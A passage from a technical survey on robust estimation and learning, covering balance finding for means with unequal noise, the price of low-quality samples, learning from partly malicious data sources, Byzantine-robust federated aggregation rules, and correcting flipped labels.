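1. Centre the window at c + Δ and check that its left half contains significantly more samples than its right half.
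2. Centre it at c − Δ and check that its right half contains significantly more.
3. If both checks succeed, conclude that μ lies between c − Δ and c + Δ.

A difference counts as significant if it exceeds √(C·T·log n), where T is the number of samples in the window and C is a constant.

To see why the conclusion holds, suppose μ is to the left of c − Δ. The density of every sample is symmetric about μ and falls with distance from it, whatever its variance. A window centred to the right of μ therefore has, on average, at least as many samples in its left half as in its right half, so Step 2 would be very unlikely to succeed.

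The full algorithm runs this test for many values of w and Δ. It computes these values from the data by finding the shortest intervals that contain 2, 4, 8 and so on samples and multiplying their lengths by powers of two. It therefore doesn't need to know m or the noise level of the good samples. Each successful test gives an interval for μ, and the algorithm returns a point that lies in all these intervals. One of the widths is infinite, and that test compares all the samples on the left with all those on the right, much as the median does. The running time is nearly proportional to n.

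Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is

(n/m⁴)^(1/6) if m is between n^(1/4) and n, and (n/m⁴)^(1/2) if m is between about log n and n^(1/4).

Liang and Yuan had already proved that, for nearly the whole range of m, no method can improve on these rates. This table compares the errors for a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Good samples | Learner knows which are good | Balance finding | Median |
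|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 1.0 | unlimited |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | unlimited |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0046 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

With 10,000 good samples, the effective sample size is about 2,200 for balance finding and 100 for the median. The actual errors are larger because the proofs for both methods include a factor of at least √(log n), which is 3.7 here.

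The method works only if the noisy samples are centred on the truth. If an adversary added about a hundred nearly identical false values among a million records, they would pass the test, because a very narrow window around them contains almost nothing else. The intervals from the false cluster and the real one would have no point in common. The same hundred records would move the median by only about 0.01. Balance finding relies on small, tight clusters, which helps it make better use of clean data but also makes it easy to mislead.

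### Moderate noise hides the good samples best

Compton and Valiant's proof shows which noise levels are hardest to handle. Let N be the number of samples within one unit of μ, including noisy ones. A window with w = 1 detects a shift Δ when the imbalance from the good samples, about mΔ, exceeds the random variation, about √N, so its error is about √N/m. The infinite window works once about √n samples lie within Δ of μ, which gives an error of about √n/N.

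The narrow window is accurate when N is small, because few noisy samples interfere, and the infinite window is accurate when N is large, because many samples lie close to μ. The worst case occurs when the two errors are equal, at N = (m√n)^(2/3), and substituting this N gives the rate (n/m⁴)^(1/6). In the example, N is about 46,000, which corresponds to 990,000 noisy samples with σ of about 21.5.

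At this noise level, the good samples are very hard to tell apart from the noisy ones. A learner who knew the σ of every sample would have the equivalent of 12,100 clean samples, 10,000 from the good ones and 2,100 from the noisy ones. If the learner knows only that 1% of the samples have σ = 1 and the rest have σ = 21.5, but not which are which, the Fisher information is equivalent to only about 2,900 clean samples. A plain average of the whole dataset is as accurate as an average of 2,200 clean samples, so finding the good samples hardly seems worth the effort here.

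Noisier samples would do less damage. If the other 990,000 had σ = 1,000, the unlabelled good samples would be worth about 6,700 clean ones, because so few noisy samples would lie among them. Huber's least informative distribution has moderate tails for a similar reason.

This argument assumes that all noisy samples have the same variance. With many different variances, some groups of samples can hide the cluster at w = 1 without being dense enough to help the median. Compton and Valiant prove that an intermediate width still works, which is why the algorithm tries so many widths.

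### A maximum-likelihood alternative

Han and colleagues considered balance finding complicated and matched its rates using maximum likelihood. They treat the noise levels as draws from an unknown distribution G, so each sample comes from a mixture of normal distributions centred at μ with different widths. They choose the μ and G that make the observed data most probable. The learner doesn't have to specify m or the shape of G.

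Their program first sets μ to the median and finds the best G for that μ. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. The program then searches a grid for the best μ given that G, and repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising. The joint problem is not convex, so the final answer could still be only a local optimum.

The error bound adapts to the dataset and, up to logarithmic factors, matches a standard lower bound for a learner who knows the distribution of noise levels but not which sample has which level. The proof requires the σᵢ to lie within a known range, because the likelihood becomes infinite if a curve of zero width is centered exactly on one sample. In experiments, the method worked well without this restriction.

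Han and colleagues compared methods on 150 simulated datasets per setting. The good samples had σ between 0.7 and 1, the others had σ between 1 and 150, and there were either n^(1/3) or n^(1/2) good samples. The likelihood method had a lower average error than both the median and Liang and Yuan's clipping method. In another test, 1% of the samples had σ = 1 and the rest had σ = 30. The likelihood method's error was close to that of a maximum-likelihood estimate that used the true G.

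This suggests that the method extracts most of the information in unlabelled data. But knowing each sample's σ in that test would reduce the error by another factor of 2.3 in large datasets, according to the same Fisher information calculation as before.

### A second measurement with the same noise

Suppose now that each user rates two products instead of one, and that a user's ratings of both have the same σ. Compton and Valiant show that this nearly removes the cost of not knowing the variances. The error becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

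1/√(Σ 1/σᵢ²), with the most precise sample left out of the sum.

The algorithm uses one rating to select samples for the other. For a candidate value of the first product's quality, it keeps only users whose first rating is close to that value, then looks for balance in their second ratings. A noisy user passes the selection only by luck, and would need to be lucky again to interfere with the balance test.

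In one dimension, a sample with noise σ lands within one unit of μ with probability about 1/σ. With two measurements, the probability that both land there is about 1/σ². For the hardest case above, this reduces the number of interfering samples from about 46,000 to about 2,100, well below the 10,000 good ones. In general, a group of n samples with noise σ leaves about n/σ² interfering samples and carries about as much information as n/σ² clean samples. Noisy samples can therefore crowd out the good ones only if they carry a similar amount of information.

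The most precise sample has to be left out because the learner cannot identify it. If one user in a million knew both qualities exactly, nothing in the data would distinguish that user's pair of ratings from the others.

Chierichetti and colleagues had already shown that the problem is easier still with more than about log n measurements per sample, because the distance between two samples then reveals their combined variance.

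### Different noise in different directions

A second dimension helps when a sample's noise in one coordinate indicates its noise in the other. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and lets every sample have its own covariance matrix, so a sample can be precise in one coordinate and far off in another. Of N samples in D dimensions, a fraction α have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and the rest are unrestricted.

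An adversary can build the hardest one-dimensional problem into a single coordinate, so the error can't be smaller than in one dimension. Up to logarithmic factors, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the best possible error is

f + √(D/(αN)),

where f is the error of balance finding in one dimension, and that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves it. The other term is the error of averaging the good samples if the learner knew them.

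With a million samples, 1% of them good, and 100 dimensions, f is 0.022 and the other term is 0.10. Not knowing which samples are good therefore raises the error from 0.10 to about 0.12. Running balance finding separately in each coordinate would give an error of 0.022 × √100 = 0.22. In two dimensions f is still the larger term, so the near-complete recovery that Compton and Valiant achieved with equal noise is impossible here.

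The algorithm begins with a rough estimate within about √D of μ, and keeps each sample with a probability that decreases as its squared distance from that estimate grows. Most good samples survive because they also lie about √D from μ. The survivors have limited total variance, so their variance must be small in at least half of the directions. The algorithm averages the survivors in those directions, then repeats the process in the remaining ones. It uses balance finding once only a few directions are left.

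Selecting samples near the rough estimate biases their average towards it. The bias in any direction is proportional to the variance in that direction, so the algorithm averages only in directions with low variance. Each full pass roughly halves the error until it reaches the optimal level.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, includes the problem of extending empirical Bayes methods such as Han and colleagues' to high dimensions.

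### Regression with unequal noise

*Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (Compton and Schramm, 2026) extends balance finding to linear regression. For trial coefficients b, the algorithm takes the samples whose residuals are within a width w of zero and adds up their predictors xᵢ, with a plus sign if the residual is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. At the true coefficients β, the sign of a residual doesn't depend on xᵢ, so the terms tend to cancel. If b is far enough from β, the sum points towards β for some w. The algorithm combines the sums for several widths and repeatedly moves b in the resulting direction.

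With d coefficients, the error is of order √d·(n/m⁴)^(1/6) once m exceeds about d^(3/4)·n^(1/4). Earlier methods, including regression with Huber's loss, needed about √(nd) good samples. With a million samples and ten coefficients, the thresholds are about 180 and 3,200. However, the theorem multiplies the lower threshold by the fifth power of a logarithm, which is more than a million, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this example. Compton and Schramm also had to modify the algorithm considerably to get good results in simulations.

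Compton and Schramm use an extreme case to ask whether a fast method could need even fewer good samples. Suppose m samples have no noise and the rest have σ = 1. In principle, d + 1 exact samples are enough, since a plane that passes through that many points must be the right one. With ten coefficients this means 11 samples, but trying every possible group of 11 would take far too long. Compton and Schramm conjecture that no fast algorithm can find the exact samples until m reaches about d^(3/4)·n^(1/4), and prove this for statistical query algorithms.

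### The price of quality

All these results measure the loss in accuracy when the learner doesn't know the noise levels. Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2026), in *Price of Quality*, ask instead how many low-quality samples can replace one high-quality sample. One of their motivating examples is a dataset with a few labels from experts and many from a language model.

They study sparse recovery, where an outcome depends on only s of p predictors and the learner wants to find out which. The predictors are independent standard normal variables, and each relevant one has a coefficient of 1. There are n₁ samples with noise variance σ₁² and n₂ with a larger noise variance σ₂². The learner knows s, tries every set of s predictors and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. If the learner also knows the noise levels, it divides each residual by that sample's σ before squaring.

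Chaabouni and Gamarnik prove that the learner identifies all but a fraction δ of the relevant predictors, with high probability, if

a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ is slightly larger than 2s·log(p/s),

where a₁ and a₂ depend on the noise levels. This form of the condition applies when s is a small share of p. The ratio γ = a₁/a₂ is their price of quality. If a dataset meets the condition, it still does after γ low-quality samples replace one high-quality sample.

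When the learner knows the noise levels,

γ = log(1 + δs/(2σ₁²)) / log(1 + δs/(2σ₂²)).

When the learner doesn't know them,

γ = log(1 + δs(2σ₂² − σ₁²)/(2σ₂⁴)) / log(1 + δs/(2σ₂²)).

These are the prices for s = 100, δ = 0.1 and σ₁² = 1.

| Noise variance of low-quality samples | γ, noise levels known | γ, noise levels unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 2.0 |

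If both kinds of noise are large compared with the signal and the noise levels are known, the number of low-quality samples that one high-quality sample is worth approaches σ₂²/σ₁², the same ratio that inverse-variance weighting gives for a mean. If the noise levels are unknown, this number is at most 2 − σ₁²/σ₂², so it never exceeds two. It approaches one if the noise levels are unknown and both kinds of noise are small compared with the signal.

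### Where the two-for-one limit comes from

A plain average also gains little from a few clean samples when most of its samples are noisy, because with equal weights a clean sample can do little more than dilute the noise of the others. For example, the average of 1,000 samples with variance 100 has a variance of 0.100. Adding 10 noiseless samples lowers it to 0.098, as does adding 20 more noisy ones.

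The limit therefore makes sense for a learner who weights every sample equally. It describes a sufficient condition for one estimator, not the value of good data in general. A dataset that fails the condition may still be large enough, and the true exchange rate may differ.

The condition can be very loose. With p = 10,000, s = 100 and δ = 0.1, about 514 samples with noise variance 1 are enough. If one sample with variance 100 is added, the condition for unknown noise levels requires about 9,700 variance-1 samples, but one noisy sample can't plausibly make the problem 19 times harder. The requirement jumps because the proof sets one parameter to suit the noisiest samples and then applies it to all of them. Chaabouni and Gamarnik acknowledge that they loosened the bound to keep the formula simple.

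They also doubt that this estimator is the best choice when the noise levels are unknown. If noise dominates the outcomes, yᵢ² is a rough measure of the noise variance of sample i, so the learner could divide each squared residual by yᵢ². They don't analyse this version. Balance finding shows that a learner estimating a single mean can exploit differences in noise without any labels, and the same may well be possible here.

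The result for known noise levels has a tighter proof, though Chaabouni and Gamarnik haven't shown that its condition is necessary either. The result supports their advice to record how uncertain each label is and weight the loss accordingly.

### Sparse recovery with a fast algorithm

Trying every set of predictors is impossible for large p. The standard fast method is the LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Chaabouni and Gamarnik prove that the LASSO with equal weights finds the relevant predictors and their signs if the total number of samples n₁ + n₂ is slightly larger than

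2s·log(p − s) + s + 1,

and fails if it is slightly smaller. In the example with p = 10,000 and s = 100, the threshold is about 1,940 samples. High-quality and low-quality samples count equally towards it, so the price of quality in this sense is 1. Unlike the two-for-one limit, this threshold is both necessary and sufficient, but it also applies to only one method.

Noise still matters because success also requires n/σ² to be much larger than (1 + s/ρ²)·log(p − s), where σ² is the average noise variance and ρ is the smallest nonzero coefficient in absolute value. A plain average of the n samples is as accurate as an average of n/σ² samples with variance 1. With ρ = 1 in the example, the right-hand side is about 930. If every sample had variance 100, the learner would need far more than 93,000 samples, so the threshold of 1,940 would be irrelevant.

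Chaabouni and Gamarnik did not extend the proof to a LASSO that weights samples by precision, because the weights destroy a matrix structure that the proof depends on. Their results therefore do not show how much this fast method would gain from knowing the noise levels.

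## Many data sources, some of them malicious

Datasets often record where each sample came from, such as a hospital, a phone or a paid annotator. The record doesn't show which sources are honest. But if an adversary controls only some sources, a learner can compare whole sources with one another, and distortions too small to notice in single samples add up across a source's data. The adversary can then do less harm as each source contributes more data, whereas without the record, more data doesn't reduce the harm.

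### The limit when nobody knows the source

Suppose a learner is trained to classify emails as spam or not, and an adversary controls each training example with probability α. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that no learner can guarantee an error rate below α/(1−α), even with unlimited data.

The proof uses two candidate rules that can produce the same data. Suppose a share p of all emails are newsletters, and the rules differ only on whether newsletters are spam. The adversary makes every corrupted example a wrongly labelled newsletter. Correctly labelled newsletters then make up (1−α)p of the data and wrongly labelled ones make up α. If p = α/(1−α), the two shares are equal, and the data look the same whichever rule is true. A learner that picks the wrong rule misclassifies every newsletter, which gives an error of 11% when α is 10%.

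This limit applies only to learners that always give the same answer for the same input. A learner that tosses a coin for each newsletter is wrong on only half of them. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs a randomized learner whose error is half the Kearns–Li limit, using a reasonable number of samples, for every class of rules learnable from clean data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner can do better. At α = 10% the error is still 5.6%, and more data doesn't reduce it.

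### What changes when samples come in batches

Knowing which source supplied each measurement can make an estimate of a mean more robust. Suppose 100 sources each supply 10,000 measurements with standard deviation σ, and ten of the sources are malicious. If the learner pools all million measurements, one-sided corruption can shift even the best estimator by 0.14σ. If it instead uses median-of-means, with each source as one block, it takes the median of the 100 source averages. The honest averages have a standard deviation of only 0.01σ, so the ten malicious sources can shift the median by about 0.0014σ.

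Qiao and Valiant (2017) studied this effect for probabilities in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. An example is how likely each word is to be the one someone meant when they mistyped on a phone. If each source provides m samples and a fraction α of the sources are malicious, the best achievable error is of order α/√m. No learner can get below α/√(2m), even with infinitely many sources. With one sample per source, the problem is ordinary contamination and an error of order α is unavoidable, as Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) point out in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*.

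The benefit depends on the corruption being concentrated in some of the sources. If an adversary can corrupt a tenth of the samples in every source, the learner has no clean sources to compare with, and the Kearns–Li limit applies again.

### Comparing sources by discrepancy

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea from means and probabilities to learning in general. In its setting, N sources provide m samples each. An adversary controls a fraction α < 1/2 of the sources and may fill them with anything. The samples in the other k = (1−α)N sources are clean and all come from the same distribution.

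Their algorithm compares sources by how they would rate the same classifiers. For a classifier h, let R̂ᵢ(h) be its error rate on the data from source i. The discrepancy between sources i and j is

the largest value of |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)| over all classifiers h in the class.

If a spam filter makes 5% errors on one source and 35% on another, the discrepancy is at least 0.30. Two sources can contain quite different emails and still have a small discrepancy, as long as no classifier in the class performs very differently on them. The learner then proceeds as follows:

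1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep each source whose discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the sources.
3. Merge the data from the sources it has kept, and choose the classifier with the lowest error on the merged data.

The threshold comes from how much error rates vary by chance. It is 2s, where s is a margin such that, with high probability, every classifier's error rate on every clean source is within s of its true error rate. For most standard classes, s is of order 1/√m.

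Each clean source is within s of the truth, so the discrepancy between any two is at most 2s. Since more than half of the sources are clean, every clean source is close to enough others to be kept. When all sources are clean, the learner therefore keeps every sample with high probability, much as the spectral filter does when it finds no excess variance.

A corrupted source can also avoid rejection, but only if it is within 2s of at least half of the sources. Those sources can't all be corrupted, so at least one is clean and therefore within s of the truth. Any classifier's error rate on the corrupted source is then off by at most 3s. Corrupted sources make up at most a fraction α of the merged data, so together they distort any error rate by at most 3αs.

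### How much accuracy this recovers

The excess error is the learner's error rate minus that of the best classifier in the class. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Konstantinov and colleagues' bound on it is

1/√(km) + α/√m.

The left-hand term is the usual error from km clean samples, and the right-hand term is the error that surviving corrupted sources can add. With N = 100, m = 10,000 and α = 0.1, each term is about 0.001, so the total error is about 0.002. Using one clean source would give an error of 0.01, and knowing which 90 sources were clean would reduce it to 0.001. The learner therefore has 900,000 clean samples but gets the same error as it would from about 237,000 samples known to be clean.

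The constants in the full bound reduce the gain. The damage term has three times the weight of the other term, which raises the total from 0.002 to 0.004 on the same scale, still less than half the error from a single source. When α exceeds about 0.3, the bound no longer guarantees an honest participant a better result than training on its own data. Konstantinov and colleagues take their result as encouragement to share data even when some participants are malicious, which seems justified for small α.

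The bound assumes that the adversary controls a fixed set of sources. If the adversary can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the damage term becomes α^(1/4)/√m, or 0.0056 in the example. Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root comes from their proof technique and that the true damage is smaller.

They also don't account for computation. For classifiers with two possible labels, finding a discrepancy between two sources means training a classifier to do well on one and badly on the other. A hundred sources make 4,950 pairs, so the method would take a lot of computation for large models.

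### Merging the sources fails

A common alternative is to merge all the data and run a robust method on the result. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee an arbitrarily small error. For some distributions, the error exceeds α/(8(1−α)) with probability above 1/20, however large N and m are. At α = 0.1, this bound is about 1.4%.

Suppose the attacker again mislabels newsletters, which make up 5.6% of emails. The 90 clean sources contain about 50,000 newsletters, and the ten corrupted sources add 50,000 more with the wrong label, so about half the newsletters in the merged data are mislabelled. But mislabelled newsletters make up half of each corrupted source, so a classifier that makes no errors on the clean sources has a 50% error rate on the corrupted ones. The discrepancy test would reject the corrupted sources immediately.

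### More sources cannot replace more samples per source

The damage term α/√m doesn't contain N. This table gives the rate for 100 million samples, split among the sources in three different ways, with a tenth of the sources corrupted.

| Sources | Samples per source | Error rate, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 |

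A million small sources give fifty times the error of a hundred large ones. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because Konstantinov and colleagues prove that any learner can have an excess error above α/(8m), however many sources there are. Something that appears only about once per source is easy to fake, because a source with one false example of it looks the same as a clean one.

This lower limit is far below the upper bound. With m = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the lower limit is about a millionth, while the damage term in the upper bound is a thousandth. Damage of order α/√m is known to be unavoidable when estimating means and probabilities, but a better method might exist for classification.

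Sometimes the learner knows how likely each contributor is to be corrupted. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) find that the optimal estimator may then discard every sample whose corruption probability exceeds a threshold that depends on all the other samples' probabilities. When samples are noisy but not corrupted, the optimal estimator always gives each one some weight.

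### Median and trimmed mean in distributed training

In federated learning, the sources keep their data and a central server trains a shared model. In each round, the server sends the current model to the sources. Each source uses its own data to compute a gradient, a vector that indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. The server then averages the gradients and updates the model. One malicious source, which computer scientists call Byzantine, can move the average anywhere by sending an enormous vector.

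Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements for the average: the coordinatewise median and a coordinatewise trimmed mean that removes a fraction β of the values at each end.

| | Coordinatewise median | Coordinatewise trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | α/√m + 1/√(Nm) + 1/m | β/√m + 1/√(Nm) |
| Must know an upper bound on α | no | yes, β must be at least α |
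| Assumption about clean gradients | limited skewness | tails that fall off exponentially |
| 100 sources of 10,000 samples, α = β = 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 sources of 100 samples, α = β = 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

No method can improve on the rate α/√m + 1/√(Nm). The median's extra term, 1/m, is the same skewness error that limits median-of-means. It matters when there are many small sources, such as phones, and in the last row it makes the median's bound six times as large as the trimmed mean's. But the trimmed mean has this advantage only if the learner can safely set β to 1%. With β at 10%, its bound rises to 0.011. The median is also less efficient on clean data, which the rates don't show.

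These rates leave out the number of parameters d. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), both rules can have errors √d times the best possible if we assume only that the variance of the gradients is bounded in every direction. This is again the weakness of coordinatewise methods in high dimensions.

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits, which they divided at random among 40 machines. On two of the machines, every label y was replaced by 9 − y, but both otherwise followed the protocol. Averaging gave a test accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 88.0% when all the machines had correct labels. The median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%, so each recovered about nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

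### Honest sources that differ from one another

Because the digits were divided among the machines at random, the honest machines all had similar data. Real hospitals treat different patients and use different equipment, so an honest hospital can look like an attacker.

Konstantinov and colleagues' test becomes less tolerant of such differences as the data grow. For two-label classifiers, with 100 sources and 95% confidence, the part of the threshold that doesn't depend on the class of classifiers is about 0.085 when each source has 10,000 samples and 0.0085 when each has a million. Suppose the same classifier's error rate is 2 percentage points higher at one hospital than elsewhere because its patients are harder to diagnose. That difference alone wouldn't exclude the hospital with 10,000 samples per source, but it would with a million, and the learner would then discard a million clean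 samples.

*Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how pooling different sources introduces bias, learning from each one separately loses the benefit of the others' data, and sharing information without protection lets a few corrupted sources ruin the results for all of them.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated the unavoidable part of the damage. They measure disagreement by the average squared distance between the honest sources' gradients and their mean, and assume that it is at most

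G² + B² × (squared length of the mean gradient).

G describes the disagreement that remains when the model is at its best, and B describes how quickly disagreement grows away from that point. They prove that no method can give any guarantee once α reaches 1/(2+B²). This is one half if B = 0, but only one sixth if B = 2. Below that limit, the excess loss can be at least

(1/8μ) × αG² / (1 − (2+B²)α),

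where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With α = 0.1, raising B from 0 to 2 doubles this floor.

Their proof again uses two cases that look the same. A share α of the sources strongly favour one model, an equal share strongly favour another, and the rest have only a weak preference. Either of the opposed groups could be malicious, and the server can't tell which. More samples don't help, because the disagreement isn't caused by sampling noise. Only outside information, such as trusted reference data, could identify the malicious group. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument to prove a lower bound for training on random batches of data.

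Excessive caution has a cost even when nobody attacks. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) considers a server that prepares for f̂ malicious sources when there are really f. In the worst case, the squared gradient of the honest loss, which would be zero at an optimum, stays on average at or above

f̂G² / (N − f − f̂).

With 100 honest sources and no attackers, preparing for ten attackers gives 0.11G², and preparing for thirty gives 0.43G². The server treats the most unusual honest sources as potential attackers and never fully learns from them.

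### When the plain average is more robust

A robust aggregation rule can do more harm than the attack if the honest sources differ enough and the attack is weak enough. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study malicious sources that can change only their labels and otherwise follow the protocol. These sources' gradients can therefore lie at most some distance A from the honest average, so a fraction α of such sources moves the plain average by at most αA. A robust rule may discard honest sources that lie far from the others, and the resulting error grows with the differences between honest sources. Peng and colleagues prove that when these differences are large, the mean's error is of the best possible order, and their experiments support this.

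In Yin and colleagues' digit experiment, which also used false labels, the mean did much worse than the median. This is compatible with the earlier result because their honest machines all had similar data. The choice of rule for handling mislabelled data should therefore depend on how much the honest sources differ. The mean remains unsafe if a source might send arbitrary vectors.

### Which hospitals the rules discount

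In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight rules on medical data, keeping the real split among hospitals. One dataset has skin images from six centres. The largest, centre 0, holds 9,930 training images (53% of the total), and the smallest holds 351.

Malkani trained each model with all six centres honest, with one centre removed, and with that centre malicious. Comparing the last two separates the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. The table gives accuracy averaged over types of skin lesion. The server prepares for one attacker, and centre 0 is the one removed or malicious. The last column is also averaged over several kinds of attack.

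| Rule | All honest | Centre 0 removed | Centre 0 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.6% | 39.0% | 30.5% |
| Centered clipping | 49.4% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 34.5% | 36.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 37.4% | 35.1% |
| Median | 44.3% | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Mean, weighted by data size | 54.8% | 38.9% | 21.3% |
| Median, weighted by data size | 48.9% | 37.5% | 12.4% |

The median scored 5.3 points lower than the mean when every centre was honest, and only 2.5 points higher when centre 0 attacked. It treated the largest centre as an outlier, giving it about half of an equal share of influence, and gave the smallest more than one and a half times an equal share. Centered clipping shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point, much as Huber's estimator limits the influence of distant samples. It lost only 0.2 points to the mean on clean data and gained 5.6 under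 attack, so the median's larger loss on clean data brought no extra protection here.

Multi-Krum averages the five updates that lie closest to their neighbours and drops the sixth. When all centres were honest, it gave no weight to centre 3, which has 1,807 images. Average accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than with the mean, but accuracy at the worst-served centre fell from 43.8% to 36.8%.

Weighting by data size makes much better use of clean data (the weighted mean reaches 54.8%), but it is dangerous with a median. Centre 0 has more than half of the total weight, so it determines the weighted median, and the other five centres contribute almost nothing. If centre 0 is malicious, the model does no better than random guessing. Malkani recommends choosing which updates to keep without regard to data size, then applying the weights.

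The rules sometimes reject small sources rather than large ones. In a heart-disease dataset with four hospitals, they discounted the smallest, which had 30 training patients, and the median was slightly more accurate than the unweighted mean on clean data (72.8% against 70.9%). On breast-cancer data from six regions, a rule called Krum, which keeps only one update per round, chose the region with 40 patients more than four times as often as it would have if it had chosen all regions equally. Krum scored 69.0, compared with 82.0 for the mean. Centered clipping also did less well on this dataset, scoring 69.5 when the largest region attacked, slightly below the median's 71.2.

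Malkani used simple linear models and only three datasets, so the exact figures may not hold for large networks. But the main pattern follows from how the rules work, since they measure each update's distance from the others and use no information about whether its source is honest.

### Keeping unusual sources

Some training methods give more weight to sources on which the model does badly, so that it serves them better. This makes their updates larger, so a server that screens updates by size may remove the sources that the weighting was meant to help. In experiments in *FUSE* (2026), one such screen rejected 22–36% of the honest updates from the highest-loss fifth, and up to 92% under the worst attack, while catching only 61–69% of the malicious ones. Another screen accepted nearly all the honest updates but caught at most 37% of the malicious ones. The paper's own method rejected at most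 10% of the high-loss honest updates and caught at least 86% of the malicious ones. The method's designers ran these tests, and an attacker who knows the method might do better, but the results show that catching attackers doesn't require rejecting so many honest sources.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the sources jointly train the part of a network that turns raw inputs into useful features, and the server combines their updates to this part with a robust rule. Each source then fits its own final layer, which it doesn't share. Honest sources that need different predictions can still agree on the features, so their updates differ less and the server is less likely to reject them. The method's error bound has no floor caused by differences between honest sources, and its terms shrink with more data or more training. The method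 requires that the same features work for all the honest sources and that each one has enough clean data of its own to fit the final layer.

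## A small trusted dataset and a large unreliable one

A small dataset known to be clean, called a trusted set, can answer questions that a learner cannot answer by comparing unreliable sources with one another. The learner can also use it to measure and correct for errors in a large unreliable dataset, and so keep samples that a filter would discard. How useful those samples are depends mostly on how much the learner knows about how they were corrupted.

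### Labels flipped at a known rate

Suppose every label Y is +1 or −1, say ill or healthy, and an imperfect test flips each label independently with a known probability ρ. A true +1 then shows up as +1 with probability 1−ρ and as −1 with probability ρ, so the observed label Ỹ averages 1−2ρ. For a true −1 the average is −(1−2ρ). Flipping shrinks the average label by the factor 1−2ρ, and the learner can undo this by dividing:

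estimate = (average of Ỹ) / (1−2ρ).

The estimate is unbiased, but the division multiplies its variance by 1/(1−2ρ)². If the two classes are equally common, a single label has variance 1 both before and after flipping, so n such labels are worth

(1−2ρ)²n

clean ones. With 30% flips this is 16% of n, and 10,000 labels do the work of 1,600. At 50% flips the labels are worthless. At 90% they are worth as much as at 10%, because the learner can simply reverse them all.

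Label errors lose more information when one class is rare. If 10% of patients are ill and the test flips 30% of labels, false positives outnumber true positives almost four to one, and 10,000 labels are only as informative as about 640 correct ones.

The same trick works for training a classifier. If ℓ(y) is the loss of some prediction when the label is y, the corrected loss

[(1−ρ)ℓ(Ỹ) − ρℓ(−Ỹ)] / (1−2ρ)

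has the same average as the loss on the true label. With enough data the effect of the flips disappears, which is impossible under the Kearns–Li limit, where an adversary chooses what to mislabel. But the learner needs the right ρ. If the true rate is 30% and the learner assumes 25%, the estimated average label is 20% too close to zero, however many labels there are.

### When a few wrong labels help

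When the goal is only to classify, the correction is sometimes unnecessary. If both classes flip at the same rate, below one half, the more likely true label for any input is also the more likely observed label, so the best classifier stays the same. In *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, Lee and Barber (2022) studied learners trained on flipped labels without correcting for the flips, and found that a few flips can even improve the result.

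For any fixed classifier, they show that the expected training loss on flipped labels is 1−2ρ times

(loss on the clean labels) + 2ρ/(1−2ρ) × (loss on completely random labels).

The added term penalises confidence because confident predictions do badly on random labels. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a standard protection against overfitting. They matter most when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly in the training data. Logistic regression can then keep lowering its loss by making its coefficients larger, and never reaches a solution. A few wrong labels prevent this by breaking the perfect separation.

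For a linear classifier with d coefficients, Lee and Barber bound the excess loss by a constant times

√ρ + √(d log n / n) / √ρ.

The bound is smallest when ρ is of order √(d log n / n), so the helpful share of flips shrinks as the dataset grows. In the paper's simulation with 50 features, a small share of flips substantially reduced the test loss with 400 training samples but did not noticeably reduce it with 2,000. The formula can't be used to choose the best share in practice, because ignoring constants it gives 0.87 for the smaller dataset, and the theorem only allows values below one half.

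Flipping labels can't add information, since a learner with clean labels could always flip some itself. It could also add the penalty directly and get the regularisation without the extra randomness. The result is still a reason not to discard suspect labels automatically when data are scarce and the model has no other regularisation.

### Estimating the errors with trusted labels

Real labelling errors are rarely this uniform. If annotators label 60% of cats as dogs but never label a dog as a cat, an uncorrected classifier learns to label every picture "dog". To correct this, the learner needs the full matrix C of error rates, where C(i, j) is the probability that a sample of class i gets the label j.

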